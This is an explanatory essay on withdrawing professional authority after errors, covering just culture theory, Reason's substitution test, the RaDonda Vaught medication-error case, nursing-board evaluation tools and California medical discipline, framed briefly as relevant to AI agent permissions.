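# Withdrawing professional authority after errors, and what it implies for AI agent permissions

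## What professional authority is, and how just culture sorts errors

Professional authority is permission to do work that the law or an employer doesn't allow everyone to do, such as prescribing drugs, operating on patients or flying passengers. Doctors, nurses and pilots hold it on condition that they work safely, and after a serious error somebody has to decide whether they keep it. Health care and aviation have developed rules and tests for making this decision, and have had many disputes over it. Companies that run AI agents (AI systems that act through tools, such as by running code or changing files) now face a similar decision about how much an agent should still be allowed to do after an incident.

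### Layers of authority

A professional's authority has several layers, and a different body can remove each one. The outermost is the licence (called a certificate in aviation), which is permission from a state or national body to practise the profession at all. In the United States, the states license doctors and nurses and discipline them under their own statutes, while a national regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides for pilots. FAA Order 2150.3C guides staff in choosing between compliance, administrative and legal enforcement action.

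A licence doesn't entitle a professional to work at any particular institution. Hospitals grant each doctor clinical privileges, which are permission to perform specific procedures there, so a licensed surgeon may have privileges for gallbladder operations but not for transplants. Nurses and airline pilots similarly depend on an employer, who can take them off duty or dismiss them without affecting their licence. The narrowest authority covers a single task. For example, a supervisor may let a trainee insert a central line only while a senior colleague watches, and can withdraw that permission the same day.

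Two people who do the same thing on the same ward may answer to different authorities. The University of Maryland Medical System (UMMS, 2020) gives its managers a one-page chart for reviewing incidents. Under the chart, if someone meant to cause harm, the manager calls human resources for an employee and the chief medical officer for a physician.

### Protecting, retraining, punishing

Authorities take permission away for three reasons, which are easy to confuse. A precautionary restriction is meant to protect people immediately, before anyone has determined who was at fault. Remedial action is meant to restore the professional's competence through training or supervised practice. A sanction is meant to punish the professional and deter others.

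The surest way to tell these apart is by what ends the restriction. A precautionary restriction should end when the investigation has answered the question that prompted it, remedial action should end when the person passes the test, and a sanction should end on a set date. The FAA's practice follows this logic fairly closely. It suspends a certificate for a fixed number of days to discipline the holder and deter others, and indefinitely when the holder must first show that they still meet the standard. It revokes the certificate when it concludes that the holder is no longer qualified. *Enforcement Actions*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), points members to separate lists in Order 2150.3C of conduct that shows a lack of care, judgement or responsibility, which ordinarily leads to revocation, and conduct that generally warrants indefinite suspension.

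One suspension can serve all three purposes. Suppose a hospital suspends an anaesthetist for thirty days after she injects the wrong drug. The suspension immediately prevents her from repeating the error on another patient. She spends two of the weeks retraining on a simulator. She also loses a month's pay, and all her colleagues know why.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer whose primer brought these ideas to hospital executives, would count only part of that as discipline. In *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, Marx (2001) defines disciplinary action as harm that an authority imposes to deter future conduct, and he treats moving someone off a task as separate. Britain's aviation regulator drew a similar line in a 1993 policy that Marx quotes. It expected airlines not to discipline staff in ways that might inhibit reporting, "except to the extent that action is needed in order to ensure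 safety". The distinction between purposes is sound, but it is less help to the anaesthetist, who loses the month either way, or to a colleague deciding whether to report his own near miss.

### Reports come from the people with most to lose

Those reports matter because the bodies that withdraw authority rarely see an error happen. They learn of it from the people involved, who stand to lose something. Marx cites testimony to the US Congress by Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor of public health, that hospital incident systems captured only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors. By that account, health workers often report only what they cannot conceal. *Assessment of nurse’s perceived just culture*, a later paper, lists fear of punishment or blame, and doubt that a report will change anything, among the reasons front-line staff keep quiet.

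Some disciplinary policies make it sensible not to report an error. Marx reprints a 1996 policy from a US airline under which an employee who made an error of judgement and told management within ten minutes got a disciplinary letter and five days off without pay. A second mishap or a failure to report meant dismissal. The employee therefore had to weigh a certain penalty for reporting against a larger one that applied only if somebody found out. State law could also discourage reporting. Washington State's statute on professional conduct, as Marx quotes it, listed negligence that harms a patient alongside fraud, dishonesty and the misuse of drugs.

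Promising never to punish anyone would remove the fear, but it has an obvious flaw. Some people do turn up drunk.

### Reason's substitution test

Just culture is an attempt to keep staff reporting errors without that promise. It is a policy of responding to an error according to the kind of conduct behind it, regardless of how much harm it caused. The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its standard form in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), where he argues that a "no-blame" culture is neither feasible nor desirable, because the workforce would not find a blanket amnesty credible. Staff need enough trust to report, and a clear idea of where the line runs between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors, repeats that a reporting culture requires a just one.

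To find the line, Reason borrows a test that Neil Johnston had published two years earlier. The test is to imagine the person who made the error replaced by someone from the same line of work with comparable qualifications and experience. Given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time, would the substitute probably have done anything different? If not, blame serves no useful purpose. He would also ask the person's peers whether they could be sure that they would not have done the same.

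The test comes late in a longer sequence, which Reason applies separately to each unsafe act in an accident:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its result? Then it is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Were drugs or alcohol involved, and was there a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure, and was that procedure available, workable, intelligible and correct?
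4. Would a comparable peer have done the same?
5. If not, does poor training, poor selection or inexperience explain the difference?

Failing the substitution test therefore does not prove guilt. Reason gives the example of the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A properly trained colleague would have wired the signals differently. But the technician had largely taught himself and nobody had supervised him adequately, so Reason attributes the error mostly to the system.

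The English judge Lord Denning took the rival view in *Alidair v Taylor* (1978), holding that in some jobs the stakes are so high that a single failure to meet the standard can justify dismissal. James Reason answers that everyone in such jobs is fallible, so employers who applied this rule would eventually dismiss them all. He estimates that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless, but he bases this on experience and gives no count.

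### From four categories to three

Marx's primer started from four labels that people already used for blameworthy conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. Human error meant inadvertently doing something other than what one should have done. Negligence meant failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed, and recklessness meant consciously disregarding a visible and significant risk.

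These categories overlap in Marx's own scenarios. In one, a phlebotomist (a technician who draws blood) wants to turn off the bright lights that are annoying her patient, so she labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although the rule is to label them at the bedside. Another patient's tube gets mixed in, and her patient has a bad transfusion reaction. Marx counts this as error, negligence and a knowing violation, but not recklessness, because she saw no significant danger in what she did. In another scenario, a technologist who dislikes her supervisor skips a required second check and forges a colleague's initials. Although the blood happens to be correct and nobody is hurt, Marx ranks her conduct as the most culpable in the scenarios.

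One reason not to punish every knowing violation is that they are common. One US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, mostly through habits that had developed without anyone seeing that they added risk. If an airline punishes every violation, employees will say they followed the procedure, and the airline will never learn about the habits.

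Negligence is harder, and Marx gives arguments for and against punishing it. One argument against is that people who do not notice a risk cannot be deterred from taking it. The commentary on the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, argues that the prospect of punishment gives people one more motive to take care beforehand. Marx favors letting negligent employees report safely. He cites "tremendous reductions" in adverse events in aviation and industrial safety but gives no figures, so his case, at least in the primer, rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement.

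The model had three categories by 2007, when PSNet, the US government's patient-safety site, published the interview *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*. *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, an article for hospitals from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, sets out the version now in general use.

| Behaviour | What it means | Usual response |
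|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip, lapse or mistake | Console the person; change the system |
| At-risk behaviour | A chosen shortcut whose risk the person did not see or wrongly thought justified | Coach the person; remove whatever rewards the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sanction, from a reprimand up to dismissal |

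Negligence and rule violation are no longer separate categories. A careless slip now counts as human error, while a knowing violation can count as either at-risk or reckless behaviour, depending on how the person saw the risk. ECRI stresses that disregarding a risk is what matters, which is different from disregarding a policy. Coaching here means talking with the person about a danger they had stopped seeing. ECRI distinguishes it from counselling, which is often the first formal step towards discipline.

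Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) notes that Marx's own 2019 account adds two behaviours to these three: knowingly causing harm, which is sometimes justified, and purposely causing harm, which never is.

### One wrong dose, three responses

Suppose a nurse on a night shift has an order to give a patient 1 mg of an opioid painkiller. The cupboard holds two vials of the same size, one ten times as strong as the other. She injects 10 mg, the patient's breathing slows dangerously, and he spends two days in intensive care before he recovers. With all of these facts the same, the wrong dose could have come about in different ways.

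**She misreads the label.** The barcode scanner is out of service, so she follows the written fallback and checks the vial against the order by eye. The two labels differ by a single zero, and she reads the one she expects to see. She made no unsafe choice. When asked Reason's question, other night nurses say they might have misread it too. Her manager consoles her and lets her keep her full authority, and the pharmacy moves the strong vials to another cupboard.

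A nurse skips the scan and picks up the wrong vial. The scanner works, but it fails so often that the night staff have stopped using it and press the override instead. She knew she was breaking a rule, which would be enough for discipline under many hospital policies, but she and everyone around her thought this was safe. Reviewers using the UMMS chart check whether a procedure was "routinely used", and this one was not. Her manager coaches her on what the scan catches and gets the scanner repaired. A consistent manager would also coach every other nurse on the ward who skips the scan, including those whose patients were fine.

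**She ignores the alarm.** She scans the vial, the alarm sounds, and the screen shows ten times the ordered dose. She understands that this much could stop the patient's breathing, but she injects it anyway because she wants to finish the round before her break. None of her colleagues would do this. A sanction is appropriate in this case. The hospital may dismiss her, and the licensing board may also act.

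The judgment in the alarm case depends almost entirely on what she understood when she silenced the alarm. If it goes off falsely thirty times a night and the whole ward silences it without reading it, she belongs in the same category as the nurses who skip the scan. Patient Safety Solutions reports correcting this kind of judgment. Its reviewers would first think a person who had turned down an alarm was reckless, and then learn that many others on the unit did the same.

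This also shows a weakness in the substitution test, which compares people with their peers, who may all have drifted from safe practice. Marx acknowledges this in the PSNet interview. He says everyone would call a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing in, while doctors on their rounds clean their hands perhaps half the time and keep their privileges because the culture has accepted it. In his view, a hospital can declare a practice reckless, but that lasts only as long as the hospital enforces it.

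On the night of the error, nobody knows which of the three stories is true, and the facts needed to categorize her conduct may take days to establish. Whichever is true, a charge nurse might reasonably take her off drug rounds until morning. This is a precautionary restriction, and it doesn't depend on which category her conduct falls into.

People also classify the same facts differently. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short animated films of unsafe care to 449 people in Spain, including clinicians, managers, journalists and patient representatives. Their 2,610 usable judgements matched the researchers' own classification 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with about a third expected from random guessing among three options. Agreement was highest for reckless behaviour, at 67.4 per cent,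 and lowest for at-risk behaviour, at 46.0 per cent. Everyday agreement may well be higher, because the researchers deliberately chose cases near the boundaries and nobody outside the study had validated their reference answers. But a person's authority is most likely to be disputed in such boundary cases. People also disagree about who should apply the categories, and the prosecution of the American nurse RaDonda Vaught made that disagreement public.

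### Why the harm does not count

The patient in the example suffers equally in all three versions, and the model excludes that harm by design. Most people find this the hardest part to accept. People tend to blame someone more when the result is worse, which psychologists call severity bias.

Marx describes a Texas hospital that once built that bias into a points scheme. A medication error earned a nurse 1 to 5 points for its type, 2 to 6 for the route of administration and 1 to 6 for the class of drug. The outcome added 5 points for no harm, 15 for moderate injury, 25 for severe injury and 70 for death. A nurse with more than 55 points could be fired. A single error scored at most 22 if it did no harm and at least 74 if the patient died, so nothing the nurse did or knew could move her across the threshold. Marx points out that the hospital would keep a drunk nurse whose patient was lucky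 but could fire a careful one whose patient died.

He argues against such schemes because punishment may deter someone who is deciding whether to take a risk, but does little to prevent unintended errors. People control their choices and, within limits, their chances of making a mistake, but not when a mistake affects a frail patient. Judging by outcome is also too lenient when no one is hurt, because "no harm, no foul" lets the technologist with the forged initials continue until a patient is harmed.

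A serious objection to setting outcomes aside is that criminal courts punish a drunk driver far more heavily for killing someone than for denting a fence, though the decision to drive was the same. Marx partly concedes this in the primer, where he allows that outcome sometimes has to count. By 2007 he is firmer, and holds that a reckless person should face the same action whether or not anyone was hurt. Just culture and criminal law therefore disagree about recklessness. Harm still matters for compensation, which Marx wants handled separately. New Zealand does this by paying injured patients from a public scheme and leaving reckless clinicians to the authorities.

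### Culpability and competence

Suppose the nurse who misread the label does it three more times within the year. Each time, a reviewer rightly finds an honest slip and consoles her. At some point the hospital still has to decide whether she should be giving drugs at all, and deciding whether she was to blame for each error doesn't answer that question.

The last question in Reason's decision tree is whether the person has a history of unsafe acts. Reason holds that a history does not make the latest error more blameworthy, but does point to corrective training or a talk about a different job, because some people are consistently more absent-minded than others. Absent-mindedness has nothing to do with intelligence, but it is unhelpful in a pilot. Aviation regulators also separated blame from competence when they offered leniency to pilots who report their own violations. The FAA waiver that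 Reason quotes does not cover a lack of qualification or competency.

Marx says repeated errors can come from the task or the person. A task may invite errors, as driving would if carmakers could put the brake and the accelerator in any order. A person may be distracted, grieving or shaken by the previous error, and Marx thinks it may then be right to take them off the task, provided the employer does not treat the move as a punishment. He handles lack of qualification in much the same way, since a clinician who does not know he is unqualified is not reckless. UMMS gives its managers a separate branch for repetitive errors, where they ask whether the individual's own choices are making errors more likely.

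None of these accounts gives a number. Judging competence requires error rates, but the categories sort single events. Four misreadings in 8,000 doses would mean little if other nurses on the same shifts averaged four, but a lot if they averaged one. To compare them, a hospital needs to know about everyone's errors, including the harmless ones, and it mostly knows about those that people chose to report. So a nurse who reports all four of her errors can look worse than a colleague who made six and reported one. If the hospital then takes her off drug rounds, it will be using her own reports as evidence, even if it doesn't blame her and is acting only to protect her patients.

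## The RaDonda Vaught case: one medication error judged in different ways

RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, Tennessee, told her colleagues about a fatal medication error on the afternoon she made it. Over the next four and a half years her hospital dismissed her, the state health department decided to take no action, the state nursing board revoked her licence, and a jury convicted her of homicide. All four judged much the same facts, which the Tennessee Court of Appeals described as largely undisputed in *RaDonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* (2025). People still disagree about how to classify her conduct.

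### The error and its disclosure

Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was admitted to Vanderbilt University Medical Center on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was stable and waiting for a full-body scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so a doctor ordered midazolam, a sedative that staff called by its brand name, Versed. A radiology technician said the nurses there declined to give it because Murphey would need monitoring. The nurse covering Murphey's care passed the job to Vaught, who was the unit's "help-all" nurse that day and had a trainee with her.

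Vaught went to an automated dispensing cabinet, a locked machine that normally releases only the drugs a pharmacist has approved for a particular patient. A pharmacist had approved the Versed at 2:49 pm. Vaught looked under Murphey's profile, didn't find it, and switched to the override, which is meant for emergencies and lets nurses take a drug without that approval. She typed "VE" while talking to the trainee. The cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, so the search brought up vecuronium and left out Versed. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing, while the patient stays conscious. Vaught took a vial of it at 2:59.

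She went past several warnings. A pop-up alert showed that the drug was not in the patient's profile, and a red box on the screen reserved overrides for urgent orders. The vial's red cap carried the words "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is a powder that a nurse must mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes ready to inject. PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* recounts that she turned the vial over to read the mixing directions on the back and never read the name on the front. She put the vial in a bag, wrote "PET scan, Versed 1-2 mg" on it, and walked to a department she had never visited. Radiology did not yet have the barcode scanning that might have caught the mismatch.

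Vaught gave the injection and left. Murphey lay alone in a side room while a radioactive tracer spread through her body, and the technicians watched her on a camera too blurred to show whether she was breathing. They assumed she had closed her eyes because of the light. A hospital porter found her unresponsive, and staff called the emergency team at 3:29. They restarted her heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. She died shortly after one o'clock the next morning, after doctors withdrew life support.

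The covering nurse discovered the mistake when he read the vial in the bag Vaught had handed him. Vaught went straight back to Murphey's room and told the doctors there that she had given vecuronium and that it was her mistake. Around four o'clock she filed a report in the hospital's incident system. She also handed in her work phones, and the trainee went to another nurse.

### What the hospital told the authorities

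The hospital was less forthcoming and did not report the death to the state. Tennessee required hospitals to report neglect within seven business days, but Vanderbilt's risk managers evidently read that rule as not covering a medication error. The hospital's regulatory officer later told inspectors that the death should have been reported. A doctor telephoned the county medical examiner, but the examiner's office said he mentioned a possible medication error only as hearsay and did not name the drug. The office declined the case because a brain scan had confirmed the bleed, and the death certificate listed the bleed as the cause. Hospital managers said they had promptly told the family about a possible error, but inspectors found no note of any such conversation in Murphey's chart.

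A hospital review group took vecuronium off the override list but kept rocuronium, a similar paralytic, because it judged that delay in an emergency could be fatal. Training for nurses began in March 2018.

The federal regulator gave the hospital a chance to correct its faults and keep its Medicare agreement. On 31 October 2018, inspectors arrived from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans that provides much of hospitals' income. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error* that CMS would end the agreement on 9 December unless the hospital made the corrections. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a form that inspectors and the hospital both fill in, makes an approved plan a condition of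 staying in the programme. CMS accepted Vanderbilt's plan on 29 November, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

### From no action to a conviction

Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught on 3 January 2018. That year, Tennessee's health department, which investigates complaints for the nursing board, received a complaint about her. A consultant to the board and a staff lawyer reviewed it, and on 23 October the department wrote to Vaught that the matter did not merit further action. Eight days later, the federal inspectors were at the hospital. In December, the department opened another investigation after a new complaint about the same events, and the state's criminal investigators began their own.

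A grand jury indicted Vaught in 2019. That September, the department charged her before the nursing board with unprofessional conduct, failure to keep records, and abandoning or neglecting a patient. The board heard the case in July 2021. Minutes of the Tennessee Board of Nursing's *Disciplinary Hearing* (2021) list a panel of four nurses. On the second morning, the panel heard closing arguments, deliberated, adopted the state's proposed order with some changes to the facts, and revoked her licence, all within two hours. They also fined her $3,000. Patient Safety Learning's *Tennessee Board of Nursing’s unjust decision to revoke nurse’s license* adds that she had to pay up to $60,000 in prosecution costs, and reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a non-profit that studies drug errors, was shocked.

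The board revoked Vaught's license more than three and a half years after Murphey's death, so it is hard to see the decision as an urgent measure to protect patients. The revocation also came before the criminal trial, so the board was not acting on a jury's verdict. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Tennessee court denies RaDonda Vaught’s bid to reinstate nursing license* that the jury convicted Vaught in March 2022 of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison, and in May the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

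On the homicide count, prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, but the jury convicted her of the lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide. Under Tennessee law, a reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent person ought to have been aware of the risk but was not. The jury therefore convicted her on that count without finding the state of mind required for recklessness under just culture.

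Vaught kept trying to regain her licence. Her lawyer argued that the letter of October 2018 had settled the matter, and a lawyer for the state replied that the board had acted on a second complaint (Associated Press, *Former TN nurse sentenced for dosing error seeks license return*). In March 2025 the Court of Appeals upheld the revocation, ruling that she should have raised this argument before the board.

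### The override, the unread label and the missing monitoring

The just-culture categories apply to particular acts, so each of Vaught's has to be judged separately. The override is the easiest to excuse. She described it as common practice, and she had tried the patient's profile first. If her colleagues would have done the same, she passes Reason's substitution test. But Murphey's anxiety was not an emergency, and a pharmacist had approved the right drug ten minutes earlier. That makes the override a shortcut, which is at-risk behaviour if she wrongly thought it safe. It was reckless only if she saw a serious danger in it, and a nurse who thinks she is fetching a routine sedative has little reason to. Terry Bosen, the pharmacist who directed Vanderbilt's medication safety programme, testified that the hospital let nurses override the cabinet but expected them to check what came out against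 the order. Because the override had removed the pharmacist's check, Vaught's own reading of the label had to replace it.

Vaught did not read the label, and interpretations of the case differ most on this point. Bosen later wrote to the sentencing judge that the way the cabinet handled overrides could lead a nurse to pick the wrong drug through "confirmation bias", the tendency to see what one expects to see. On that account, Vaught's failure to read the label was human error. Her own testimony gives some support for calling it at-risk behavior, because she said that nurses can become complacent when things get busy, which suggests a habit of skipping the check. But she also said that it had not occurred to her to double-check. If so, she did not decide to skip the check.

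The case for recklessness rests on the number of warnings. NewsChannel 5's *Board votes to revoke former Vandy nurse's license* (2021) quotes one board member as saying that there were "too many nursing flags" that Vaught had ignored. The board member seems to have thought that nobody could pass so many warnings without realising that something was wrong. That would be persuasive if each warning had been a fresh chance to notice the error, but once Vaught believed that the vial held Versed, that one mistaken belief could explain why she passed all of them. Her actions are direct evidence that she believed it. She wrote "Versed" on the bag and afterwards gave the bag, with the vial still in it, to a colleague, which would be unusual for someone who suspected that she had just injected a paralytic.

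Her mistake with the powder is harder to excuse, because she had to stop and mix it, and an intensive-care nurse should know that Versed needs no mixing. But not knowing something she should have known is negligence, which is what the jury found.

Leaving Murphey unmonitored was more of a choice. Vaught said another nurse told her that monitoring was unnecessary, and the radiology technician separately remembered the covering nurse saying the same. The hospital's medication policies gave no guidance on how or how often to watch a patient after such a drug. These facts support calling it an error, or at least a reasonable reliance on a colleague. But Versed can slow or stop breathing, so leaving Murphey unmonitored would have carried some risk even with the right drug. Vaught knew that nobody was monitoring Murphey, since she reminded a nurse practitioner of it after the emergency team had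 restarted Murphey's heart. Her choice would be reckless if she had also understood how dangerous it was, perhaps because she knew why the radiology nurses had refused, but nothing in her interviews or testimony shows that she understood the danger.

On the whole, the evidence best fits at-risk behaviour for the override and the monitoring, and human error for the label. The board did not have to choose between those categories because it was applying legal charges such as unprofessional conduct, for which Vaught's failure to check the drug was enough. The Court of Appeals similarly reasoned that Bosen's letter could not have overcome her admission that she failed to check. A just culture review would start from the same admission but examine why she failed to check.

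At the hearing, Vaught said that not checking was "completely my fault", though Boston 25 News (2021) reported that she also blamed flawed procedures at the hospital. The board and the courts both relied on her words in taking away her licence.

### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, doubts that examining the nurse more closely can resolve such arguments. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argues that people assign culpability to an act afterwards rather than find it in the act itself, and that those who assign it usually have power over the person they are judging. He therefore thinks that who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where the line is.

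The Vaught case gives him a good deal of support. The health department found nothing worth pursuing in October 2018, then reopened the matter in December. In between, a federal agency had threatened the state's best-known hospital and the death had become public, but Vaught's conduct had not changed. The inspection may have given the department a fuller picture, or its first review may simply have been poor. The hospital's timing is more awkward. It dismissed Vaught on the same day that it notified its leaders of the death and told them it was still convening a safety analysis. She therefore lost her job before the analysis could examine the cabinet, the missing scanner or the vague policy.

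Dekker also objects to hindsight. Anyone who knows that the vial held vecuronium sees the red cap and the powder as glaring signals. In experiments in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who learn how an episode ended rate that ending as more foreseeable, and mostly don't notice that the knowledge has changed their view. The bias affects judgements of hospitals as well. The review group that kept rocuronium on override was weighing a real danger in taking it off, even though it now looks obvious that a paralytic should not come out of a cabinet after someone types two letters.

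Severity bias adds to the distortion. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. These were experienced specialists judging cases in their own field, and a nursing board that knows a patient has died is probably susceptible too. In the criminal court, the outcome counted openly, because there could have been no homicide charge without a death.

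Even if its categories can be stretched this easily, a structured test is worth keeping because it at least makes the decisions comparable. If every reviewer answers the same questions in the same order and writes the answers down, a second reviewer or a court can find exactly where the judgments of two cases diverged. Dekker would rather begin by asking who was hurt, what they need and who has an obligation to meet that need. Those are good questions, and the Murphey family was owed answers to them, but they do not settle whether a nurse may go back to work, which a licensing board still has to decide.

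### Putting the categories on a form

American nursing boards now have such a test. NCSBN's *Board Action Pathway* (2023), a flowchart from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, appeared two years after Tennessee revoked Vaught's licence. Board members using it answer these questions from the evidence:

- Did the nurse mean to harm the patient?
- Did significant circumstances in the system contribute?
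- Did she conceal the error or falsify records?
- Did she disregard, or consciously take, a substantial risk?
- Does her employment history include similar or serious errors, and had an employer already counselled or retrained her for one?
- Could a reasonably prudent nurse have done the same in similar circumstances?

Their answers determine the category, and each category has its own list of possible actions. For human error, the board should consider taking no action, and the strongest other options are warnings and focused retraining. At-risk behaviour can bring a reprimand, probation or suspension. Revocation is listed only for reckless behaviour and bad intent. The lists are open-ended, so a board could still choose an action that isn't listed.

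For Vaught the opening questions are easy. She meant no harm, she hid nothing, and the system contributed. (The board did find that she had failed to keep a record, but she said a manager had told her that the new computer system would enter the drug automatically.) The outcome then depends on whether she did "disregard or consciously take" a substantial risk. If "disregard" requires that she was aware of the risk, the evidence that she mistook the drug for Versed counts strongly in her favour. If it includes failing to notice a risk, then she did disregard one, and revocation is again an option. The flowchart defines "substantial risk" but not "disregard", so two boards could follow every step faithfully and reach different decisions, although anyone comparing their papers could see that they had read that word differently.

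Members then weigh aggravating and mitigating factors. In Vaught's case, the aggravating factors would include her patient's vulnerability and the fact that Vaught was training a junior nurse. Mitigating factors would include the interruptions, the unclear policies and her acknowledgement of responsibility. The severity of the patient's outcome is not a listed aggravating factor.

North Carolina's nursing board takes the idea further by using numerical scores. Its Complaint Evaluation Tool is mainly for employers deciding whether to handle a nurse's error themselves or take it to the board. They score the nurse on five criteria: her general practice record, her understanding and experience, whether she followed internal policies and orders, the choice she made, and her honesty afterwards. Each score runs from 0 to 5, across columns for human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour.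 Low scores leave the matter with the employer, who may console or coach the nurse, while higher scores bring in the board's staff. A nurse who reports her own error gets the best score for honesty, and one who conceals it gets the worst.

The North Carolina Board of Nursing's similar form for students, the *Student Practice Event Evaluation Tool* (2020), shows how the scoring works. On its general-practice criterion, a student scores 0 for no earlier counselling, 2 for counselling on one related issue, 3 for counselling on the same issue, and 4 for counselling on several issues. A student scores 5 if counselling on the same or a related issue has brought little or no improvement.

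The form oddly places repeated counselling, a fact about a person's past, under the heading "reckless behaviour". A student who honestly misreads a label for the fourth time may well be unsafe to practise, but on Reason's view her history doesn't make the latest slip more blameworthy. By adding up the criteria, the form mixes competence with culpability. It also counts against students who own up, since they tend to have longer files, though the honesty criterion partly offsets this.

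Other states seem to find the tool useful anyway. Oregon's board approved it in 2016 as a guide for managers but cautioned that it was not absolute. The Oregon State Board of Nursing's *Complaint Evaluation Tool* (2022), a set of training slides, suggests why Oregon wanted one. It quotes managers and nurses who are unsure what to report, who say they will "just report everything", or who cannot understand why they were singled out for something everyone does. NCONL's *Strengthening Organizational Response* (2026), a course for nurse leaders, still teaches the North Carolina version.

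Two people using a numeric scoring grid may still give the same nurse different scores. In the Spanish study, participants had the three categories but no scoring grid, and their labels matched the researchers' less than half the time. A grid with written descriptions should improve agreement, but measuring by how much would require a trial in which several managers independently score the same events.

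### Did nurses stop reporting?

After the trial, many nurses said that colleagues would now hide their mistakes, and the American Nurses Association warned that the verdict set a dangerous precedent. The worry is reasonable, because Vaught admitted her error, as safety campaigners ask nurses to do, and still lost her job, her licence and her clean record. But there is little evidence that reporting has fallen, and much of what people cite concerns feelings and intentions.

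A survey can show that nurses are frightened, but not what they do after giving the wrong drug, when a colleague may have seen the error and the patient needs an antidote. The people who answer such surveys are also likely to be those with the strongest views on the case.

Counting reports is better, but a raw count can also mislead. Suppose a hospital received 400 medication reports in the quarter before the verdict and 340 in the quarter after. The 15 per cent fall might mean that nurses were hiding errors, that the hospital had fewer patients, or that new scanners had prevented some mistakes. Splitting the reports by harm would be more informative. Staff can hardly conceal a cardiac arrest, but a nurse who notices a wrong vial and puts it back need not tell anyone. If fear were the cause, reports of harmless errors should drop while reports of serious ones hold steady, and the drop should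 be larger in Tennessee than in states where prosecutors had shown no interest in nurses. Even then, the comparison would miss the effect on nurses in those other states who had followed the trial on television.

It is fair to say that the prosecution gave nurses a stronger motive to stay silent, but without figures like these, we can't yet tell how many acted on it.

### Kentucky's answer

In 2024, Kentucky's legislature passed House Bill 159, which gives health care providers immunity from criminal liability for harm arising from their acts or omissions in providing care. The immunity does not cover gross negligence or wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct.

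It isn't clear that this would have saved Vaught. Her supporters would say that she made an ordinary mistake and that the law was written for people like her. A prosecutor would answer that missing so many warnings, including the cap, the powder and the unread label, was gross negligence. The prosecutor could also point out that the Tennessee jury had already found a gross departure from ordinary care, which criminal negligence requires there. The law should still discourage prosecutions over simple slips, such as misreading one label, but it doesn't stop an employer from dismissing a nurse or the nursing board from revoking her licence.

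## Medical boards and the Bawa-Garba case

Tennessee's nursing board revoked RaDonda Vaught's license without first imposing a lesser sanction. Medical boards have a wider range of measures, many of which let a doctor keep working under restrictions. Their hardest cases involve a doctor who made a grave error and has since worked safely for years. In 2018, two English courts reached opposite decisions within seven months of each other in such a case, that of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee pediatrician.

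### How a state board handles a complaint

California's law on disciplining doctors shows the usual stages of a US case. Suppose a family complains to the Medical Board of California that a doctor missed a serious infection. Staff first check that the board regulates the subject of the complaint. They then get the patient's records and ask a medical consultant whether the care may have been substandard. Many complaints end there. If this one continues, investigators interview the doctor, and an outside expert in the same specialty reviews the care. If the expert finds a serious departure from the standard of care, the state's lawyers can file formal charges.

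Under California's Business and Professions Code, the medical board generally has three years from when it learns of an act to file charges against a doctor, or seven years from the act itself, whichever ends first. California's courts require clear and convincing proof before the board can discipline the doctor. Many other states require only that the charge be more likely true than not, so a doctor could lose her licence in one state but not in another on the same evidence.

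Sometimes the board can't safely wait for a full hearing. The state's Government Code allows an administrative law judge to suspend or restrict a doctor in the meantime, as a precaution, if the board will probably win its case and the likely injury to the public outweighs the likely injury to the doctor. In an urgent case the judge can act before the doctor has been heard. The state must then file charges within 30 days or the order lapses, so it can't keep a doctor suspended indefinitely while it looks for a case.

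Many charged cases end in a consent order, an agreement that avoids a hearing. Under a common form of this order in California, the board revokes the doctor's licence, puts the revocation on hold, and places her on probation for several years. She might have to take a course, pass a competence assessment, let a colleague review a sample of her charts, and stop practising alone or performing certain procedures. If she breaks the terms, the board can bring the revocation into force. The board may also add a period of suspension to a probation order. For less serious failings, it may issue a public reprimand.

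A doctor whose licence the board has revoked outright can ask for it back after a wait of some years, but the burden of proof has by then changed sides. The state had to prove that she fell short, whereas she now has to prove that she is rehabilitated. That is difficult for someone who has not been allowed to treat patients. (Her hospital decides separately about her privileges.)

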